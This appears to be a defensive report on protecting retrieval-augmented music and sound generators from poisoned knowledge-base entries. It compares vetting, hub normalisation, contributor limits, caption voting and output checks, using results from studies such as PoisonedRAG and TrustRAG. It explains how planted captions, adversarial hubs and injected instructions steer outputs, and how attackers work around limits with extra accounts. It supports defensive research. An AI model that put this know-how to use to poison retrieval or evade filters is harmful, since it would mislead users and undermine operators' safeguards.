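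A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the operator computed the hash. If an entry was already poisoned at that point, it will pass every later hash check.

Contributors can digitally sign their entries with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows which key holder submitted an entry, but not whether the entry is poisoned. Signatures are mainly useful after an entry is admitted, when an operator who discovers one poisoned entry can find and delete everything else signed with the same key.

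An operator could also limit new contributors, for instance to one entry a week until reviewers have approved 20. This would probably delay an attack like Wen and colleagues' without preventing it. The attack used only five captions per request, so an attacker could submit honest entries for a few months first or spread the planted ones over five accounts. Checking contributors' identities would make extra accounts harder to create but would also deter some honest contributors.

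Human reviewers can judge things that CLAP cannot, such as whether a drone is soothing, but they often disagree even about ordinary captions. When Guo and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the better of two captions, at least two chose the same one and none chose the other for 54% of AudioCaps pairs and 63% of Clotho pairs. Poisoned captions that resemble honest ones would be even harder to judge.

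### How much work is left for the reviewers?

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 new entries, and 25 of them are planted (five for each of five requests). An automatic check flags 80% of the planted entries and 5% of the honest ones (both rates are invented). It flags 20 planted entries and about 499 honest ones, so reviewers must review 519 entries to find the 20. At two minutes per entry, this takes about 17 hours. The other 5 planted entries enter the knowledge base without review.

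In general, if a share p of the entries is planted, and the check flags a share d of the planted entries and a share f of the honest ones, the share of flagged entries that are planted is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Because p is so small (0.0025 here), the workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate f.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Planted entries flagged | Honest entries flagged | Share of flagged entries that are planted | Review time |
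|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 20 | 499 | 3.9% | 17 hours |
| 80% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 16.7% | 4 hours |
| 20% | 6.5% | 5 | 648 | 0.8% | 22 hours |
| No automatic check | – | – | – | – | 333 hours for all 10,000 |

The rates in the third row are close to those implied by Chen, Xie and colleagues' figures for accidental errors. A CLAP check could do even worse against planted entries whose recordings match their captions.

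Reviewers also miss some of the planted entries they see. If they recognise 70% of them, they remove 14 of the 20 in the first case, and 11 of the original 25 get through. That is about two per request, which might still be enough to affect the music, since Wen and colleagues' attack worked just as well when only about half of the retrieved captions were planted.

Adding a second check with the same rates, and flagging an entry if it fails either one, would raise detection to 96% if the two checks made independent mistakes. It would also nearly double the workload, to 997 entries. In practice, the mistakes would not be independent, because an accurate caption on a matching recording could pass both checks for the same reason.

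It may be better to review the entries that are most likely to be retrieved. In Ding and colleagues' system, people already look only at captions that the retriever has returned for a request. Before admitting new entries, an operator could similarly run a list of common requests through the retriever and review every new entry that reaches the top five. For 100 requests, reviewers would check at most 500 entries, which would take about 17 hours. If planted entries reached the top five as often as Wen and colleagues' captions did (91%), the reviewers would see about 23 of the 25, provided that all five targeted requests were on the list. They would also see the captions for each request side by side, which might reveal that several new ones push the music in the same direction. This method is untested, and it would miss attacks on requests that the operator had not included.

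## Can suspicious results be filtered out when a request is made?

Vetting will miss some planted entries, so an operator may also want defences that run on each request. These can change which entries the retriever returns, reduce their effect on the generator, or check the finished clip. Wen and colleagues recommend robustness checks in the retrieval pipeline but tested none. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of such a defence on a music or sound generator. The available measurements come from image search, a music recommender and text-based question-answering systems. They suggest that simple defences can stop broad attacks but do much less against an attacker who concentrates on one kind of request.

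### Lowering the scores of hubs

An adversarial hub differs from an ordinary entry in that it matches far too many requests. Querybank normalisation, a method from *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), uses this difference to push hubs down the ranking. The operator collects typical requests in a query bank, runs them through the retriever in advance, and lists every entry that comes out on top for at least one of them. If the best match for a new request is on that list, the system replaces each entry's similarity s with

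exp(βs) / Σᵢ exp(βpᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the entry's similarities to its closest requests in the bank, and β controls the strength of the correction. An entry that resembles many requests in the bank has a large denominator and so gets a lower score. In this example, the similarities are invented and β is 20:

| Entry | Similarity to the new request | Similarity to three requests in the bank | Corrected score |
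|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Hub | 0.39 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 | 0.33 |

Without the correction, the hub would win.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested the method on image search with ImageBind, using three kinds of hub. For the two narrower kinds, the table counts only the requests that the hub targeted.

| Target of the hub | Hub ranked first, without → with the defence | Hub in the top ten, without → with the defence |
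|---|---|---|
| All requests | 85.1% → 0% | 99.0% → 12.2% |
| Requests that contain a certain word | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% |
| One cluster of similar requests | 100% → 95.3% | 100% → 99.0% |

The defence removed the universal hub from first place but hardly affected the hub aimed at a cluster. Zhang, Suya and colleagues explain that the targeted requests differ too much from the typical ones in the bank. A hub for sleep music, for example, would resemble requests about sleep and few others, so its denominator would stay small. The same probably applies to Wen and colleagues' planted captions, each of which suits a single purpose.

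An operator might still want normalisation, because it tends to improve ordinary search. In the image test, it raised how often the right picture came first from 48.4% to 49.9% when there was no attack. *Balance Act* (2023) reports a larger gain for sound with related methods. When recordings were used to search for captions in AudioCaps, the right caption came first about 30% of the time, up from 24%, although a generator searches in the other direction, from text to recordings. For picture search with CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that a simple correction raised the equivalent figure from 58.8% to 66.8%.

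The gain depends on whether the bank resembles the real requests. In *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024), a similar correction for CLIP raised the accuracy of the top result on one dataset from 50.0% to 54.2% with a bank from the same dataset, but only to 51.7% with a bank from another. For music, a bank of MusicCaps captions would therefore be a poor substitute for requests people have typed.

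#### The cost, and a weaker shortcut

Zhang, Suya and colleagues think the full defence requires too much computation for large services. The bank might need to hold millions or billions of requests, and the system has to redo its calculations whenever someone adds an entry. If the operator redoes them only occasionally, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update.

A version that compares each entry with only a small part of the bank is more than 100 times faster, but the universal hub still came first for 3.3% of requests and reached the top ten for 45.2%. The top-ten figure is more worrying for a generator that uses several entries at once.

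The amount of computation should be manageable for a small knowledge base. Checking the 5,521 captions in MusicCaps against 10,000 typical requests takes about 55 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. An operator could also keep new entries out of search results until the next update, which would remove the unprotected period.

#### A test on a music recommender

The closest test on music, in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022), used the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian site where musicians could upload their own songs. For each song, the recommender suggested the five that sounded most similar. The attack added faint noise to a song until that song appeared in the recommendations for at least 25 others. The attack succeeded for 44.1% of 5,000 songs.

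Their defence, mutual proximity, treats two songs as similar only if each is unusually close to the other. For songs x and t in a catalogue of n songs, it computes

MP(x, t) = |{ j : d(x, j) > d(x, t) and d(t, j) > d(t, x) }| / n,

where d is the distance between two songs. This is the share of songs that are further from x than t is, and also further from t than x is. A hub is close to many songs, so from its side no single one of them stands out.

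With this defence in place, the attack succeeded for only 0.4% to 5.7% of songs, even when the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. The most successful version also added much more noise. Recommendations improved too, as the number of songs the system never recommended fell from 1,663 to 408.

These results are encouraging, but the recommender compared songs with other songs, using timbre statistics instead of neural network embeddings. Hoedt and colleagues also did not test songs altered to suit one theme, the kind of attack that querybank normalisation failed to stop.

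### More entries or more sources?

Retrieving more entries (a larger k) to dilute the planted ones did not help in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where five planted captions still roughly doubled the music's similarity to the attacker's target at k = 10. It partly helped in Zou and colleagues' tests of PoisonedRAG, the attack on text systems. The system gave the false answer to 99% of HotpotQA questions at k = 5 and 41% at k = 50, when planted texts made up about a tenth of what it retrieved.

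Retrieving more passages can increase the risk. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a text system. Raising the number of retrieved passages (k) from 2 to 5 increased the chance of retrieving a planted one by about 9 percentage points on average. Adding a clean copy of the database lowered the attack's success rate by about 4 points, but poisoning the copy too raised it again by about 6.

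The two experiments differ mainly in where the planted entries rank. Pereira and colleagues appear to have planted one passage per question in each poisoned database. If that passage ranks fourth, a system retrieves it with k = 5 but not with k = 2. Wen and colleagues' planted captions already filled almost every place at k = 3, so a larger k could add little except genuine captions that matched the request less well.

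A clean source can help more because it may contain entries that match the request as well as the planted ones do. In Pereira and colleagues' study, the clean copy pushed the planted passage down about 1.7 places. For a music generator, two downloads of the same "extended" MusicCaps would not count as two sources, because both would contain any planted captions.

#### Writing good entries for common requests

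A benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues covers 13 attacks on text systems. In tests on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, they found a much larger effect when they added correct texts written for the targeted questions.

| Correct texts added per question | Success of PoisonedRAG | Success of the most resilient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% |
| 30 | 3% | 20% |

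Each added text began with the question itself, so it was as easy to retrieve as a planted one. The researchers in effect used the attacker's anchor for defence. They also knew which questions the attacker had chosen, which an operator would not know.

An operator of a music generator could do the same for the most common requests by writing captions such as "calm study music, slow felt piano, soft room sound". A language model could draft 30 captions for each of 50 purposes, and a musician could check all 1,500 in 50 hours, at two minutes each. This might work especially well with MusicCaps, which may contain few genuine captions about sleep or study. The method is untested for music, and an attacker could respond by planting more captions.

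### Limiting each contributor to one place

When Wen and colleagues' retriever returned five captions per request (k = 5), about 4.5 of them were planted. If one account had uploaded all the planted captions and the operator allowed each contributor only one of the five places, the retriever would keep the highest-ranked planted caption and fill the other four places with captions from other contributors.

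The attacker can get around this limit by opening more accounts. No one has measured how much a single planted caption changes the music, since Wen and colleagues always planted five. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, on three sets of questions.

| Accounts the attacker uses | Planted entries in the top five | False answers in the text system |
|---|---|---|
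| 1 | 1 | 44–54% |
| 2 | 2 | 64–76% |
| 3 | 3 | 78–84% |
| 5 | About 4.5 | 88–100% |

Even one planted text out of five worked about half the time, so an attack can succeed without a majority of planted texts. With five accounts, an attacker can get the same result as without the limit. Opening five accounts is easy on a site where they are free, even if it takes some time, so the limit is only useful if new accounts are hard to get or new contributors have to qualify before their texts appear in the results.

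The limit also affects honest contributors. Ten musicians wrote all the captions in MusicCaps. If each had written the same number and their captions were spread evenly over all kinds of music, the five best matches would come from five different people for only about 30% of requests. For the other 70%, the retriever would have to replace at least one caption with a worse match.

### What has worked for text systems

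Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows the results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for a prompt injection attack, in which the planted text contains instructions for what the language model should answer. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of the questions correctly.

| Defence | How it works | Success of PoisonedRAG | Success of prompt injection | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
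|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 94% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 93% | 25% |
| Perplexity | Removes texts that read unnaturally | 60% | 94% | 27% |
| Norm | Removes texts with unusually long embeddings | 61% | 94% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model explain how the texts support its answer | 57% | 41% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | Combines the texts with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 39% |
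| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 28% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of texts, then also uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 68% |

Zou and colleagues had already tested some of these ideas against their own attack. Paraphrasing lowered its success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and by 6 to 12 points on two other datasets. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because a language model had worded each planted text differently. Filtering by perplexity could not remove the planted texts without also rejecting many clean ones.

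The results for paraphrasing, duplicates and perplexity are the least encouraging, and they probably apply best to music captions, since a music generator can search text in much the same way. Paraphrasing the request might filter out a few captions that copy the user's wording, but a reworded request for sleep music would still match words such as "slow". The norm check is of little use for a retriever that uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding.

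InstructRAG could help where a language model rewrites the user's prompt. It more than halved the success rate of planted instructions, and a rewriter that had to explain how each caption helped might also ignore a hidden instruction. It was much less effective against PoisonedRAG, which plants false information instead of instructions and is therefore closer to Wen and colleagues' attack.

TrustRAG had the best results, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that it often discarded every retrieved text, even when all of them were genuine. In many of their tests, it gave over 20% fewer correct answers than an undefended system that was not under attack. Its filter looks for groups of similar texts, but genuine texts on the same subject are also similar, so it would have the same problem with five good captions for sleep music.

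### Can sounds be put to a vote?

RobustRAG suits questions with a single correct answer. It answers the question once for each retrieved text, picks out the keywords in each answer, and uses the most common keywords to write a final answer. On Natural Questions, this lowered the success rates of all seven attacks meant to produce a specific false answer to between 23% and 31%. But across all 15 datasets, most attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

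Separate pieces of music cannot be combined in this way. If a generator made one clip from each of five captions, no two would be identical, and playing them together would produce a jumble. Averaging their embeddings could produce a blend that resembles none of them. The system could choose the clip most similar to the other four, but if four of the clips came from planted captions, it would probably choose one of those. It would also have to generate five clips per request.

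A more practical option is to combine the captions by voting before generating anything. The system could take the median tempo and keep only instruments and textures that appear in at least two captions. If four captions gave tempos of 60, 64, 66 and 70 beats per minute and a planted one gave 150, the median would be 66. The system would also drop a "persistent rumble" mentioned in only one caption.

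The vote would work best with a limit on contributors, which could reduce the planted captions to one. But an attacker with two accounts could get the rumble back by mentioning it twice. The vote would also remove honest details, such as a harp that only one caption mentions, so the music could become more generic. It would not help with rare sounds, because the knowledge base may contain only one or two suitable recordings.

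### Giving retrieved material less weight

In Zhao and colleagues' sound generator, an operator can lower λ, the strength of the retrieved recording. Systems that add words to the prompt have no such control, but they can limit how many words they add. In the sleep example, the planted captions made up 89% of the prompt, and a limit of six words per caption would reduce their share to two thirds. A few words can still change the music a great deal, so the captions' influence would not fall by the same proportion.

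How much quality is lost depends on what retrieval is used for. The loss may be small for vague music requests, because retrieved keywords helped only a little in Gonzales and Rudzicz's tests and a language model can fill in missing details without a knowledge base. It would be much larger for rare sounds, which are hard to generate without retrieval. An operator could therefore reduce or drop retrieval for ordinary music and keep it for sounds the generator cannot produce on its own.

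A system can also skip retrieval when it is unnecessary. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that FLARE, a text system that retrieves only when the language model is unsure of its answer, resisted attacks well. A music generator could skip the search when a request already specifies the tempo, instruments and mood. But vague requests, which Wen and colleagues targeted, would still be exposed.

### Checking the finished clip

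Checking whether the clip matches the request would have missed most of the change in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The attack lowered the average CLAP similarity to the request by at most 0.05, and a threshold strict enough to catch such a small difference would reject a lot of ordinary music.

The system could instead compare the clip with styles that would defeat the purpose of the request. For sleep music, a language model might list horror soundtracks and dark drones, much as the attacker's model did when choosing a target. The system would then reject any clip that was closer to one of these styles than to the request. In Wen and colleagues' results, clean music was on average closer to the request, and poisoned music was closer to the target.

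This looks promising, but those averages were calculated using the attacker's exact target, which an operator would have to guess. They also don't show how much individual clips vary. A filter might reject a soft drone that a user wanted, because even pleasant drones are close to "dark drone".

#### Comparison with a clip made without retrieval

An operator who cannot guess the target could generate a second clip from the user's words alone and measure how similar it is to the first. A large difference might indicate an attack, but retrieval is supposed to change the music, and two clips made from the same prompt also differ by chance. Wen and colleagues did not generate music without retrieval, so their results cannot show whether poisoned captions change the music more than genuine ones do.

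As an invented example, suppose the two clips have an average similarity of 0.60 when the captions are genuine and 0.45 when they are planted, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. If the system rejects any clip below 0.50, it will catch 69% of the poisoned clips but also reject 16% of the clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacked, it would reject 69 poisoned clips and about 15,900 clean ones.

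That many false alarms would overwhelm human reviewers, but the system can handle them automatically by giving the user the clip made without retrieval. The user then loses only what retrieval would have added. The main drawback is that every request requires two clips, which roughly doubles the computation needed for generation.

#### Mood classifiers

A mood classifier, a model that estimates which emotion a clip conveys, could catch a frightening or agitated clip when someone has asked for calm music. It would probably be worse at catching slow, dark music, because listeners in Go and colleagues' study often rated generated clips meant to be gloomy as about as pleasant as those meant to be calm. If people disagree about such clips, their ratings are poor training data for a classifier.

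An audio language model could answer a more specific question, such as whether a clip would suit someone trying to fall asleep. The question should be based only on the user's request, not on retrieved evidence like the checklist in Liu, Wang and colleagues' music agent.

### Showing users the retrieved captions

Users could also help find bad entries, because they know what they wanted. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study already chose terms from retrieved captions before the system generated any music. But many people use such a system because they do not know musical terms. In the sleep example, they would have to recognise that "slow microtonal drift" might sound unpleasant. Most of the planted captions also look harmless, even to someone who knows the terms.

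It may be more useful to show the captions next to the finished clip, with a button that makes a new version without them. A user who dislikes the music would not have to work out which words caused the problem. If the system records which captions it used for each clip, the operator can look for captions that were often used in rejected clips. If users normally reject one clip in ten, a caption used for 200 clips, 90 of which were rejected, would be worth checking.

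An attacker could abuse the button to get good captions removed, so the operator should use rejections to flag entries for review rather than to delete them automatically. The method also works only after several users have heard the bad music, so it would miss an attack on a request that hardly anyone makes. People who use the music to fall asleep may never press the button.
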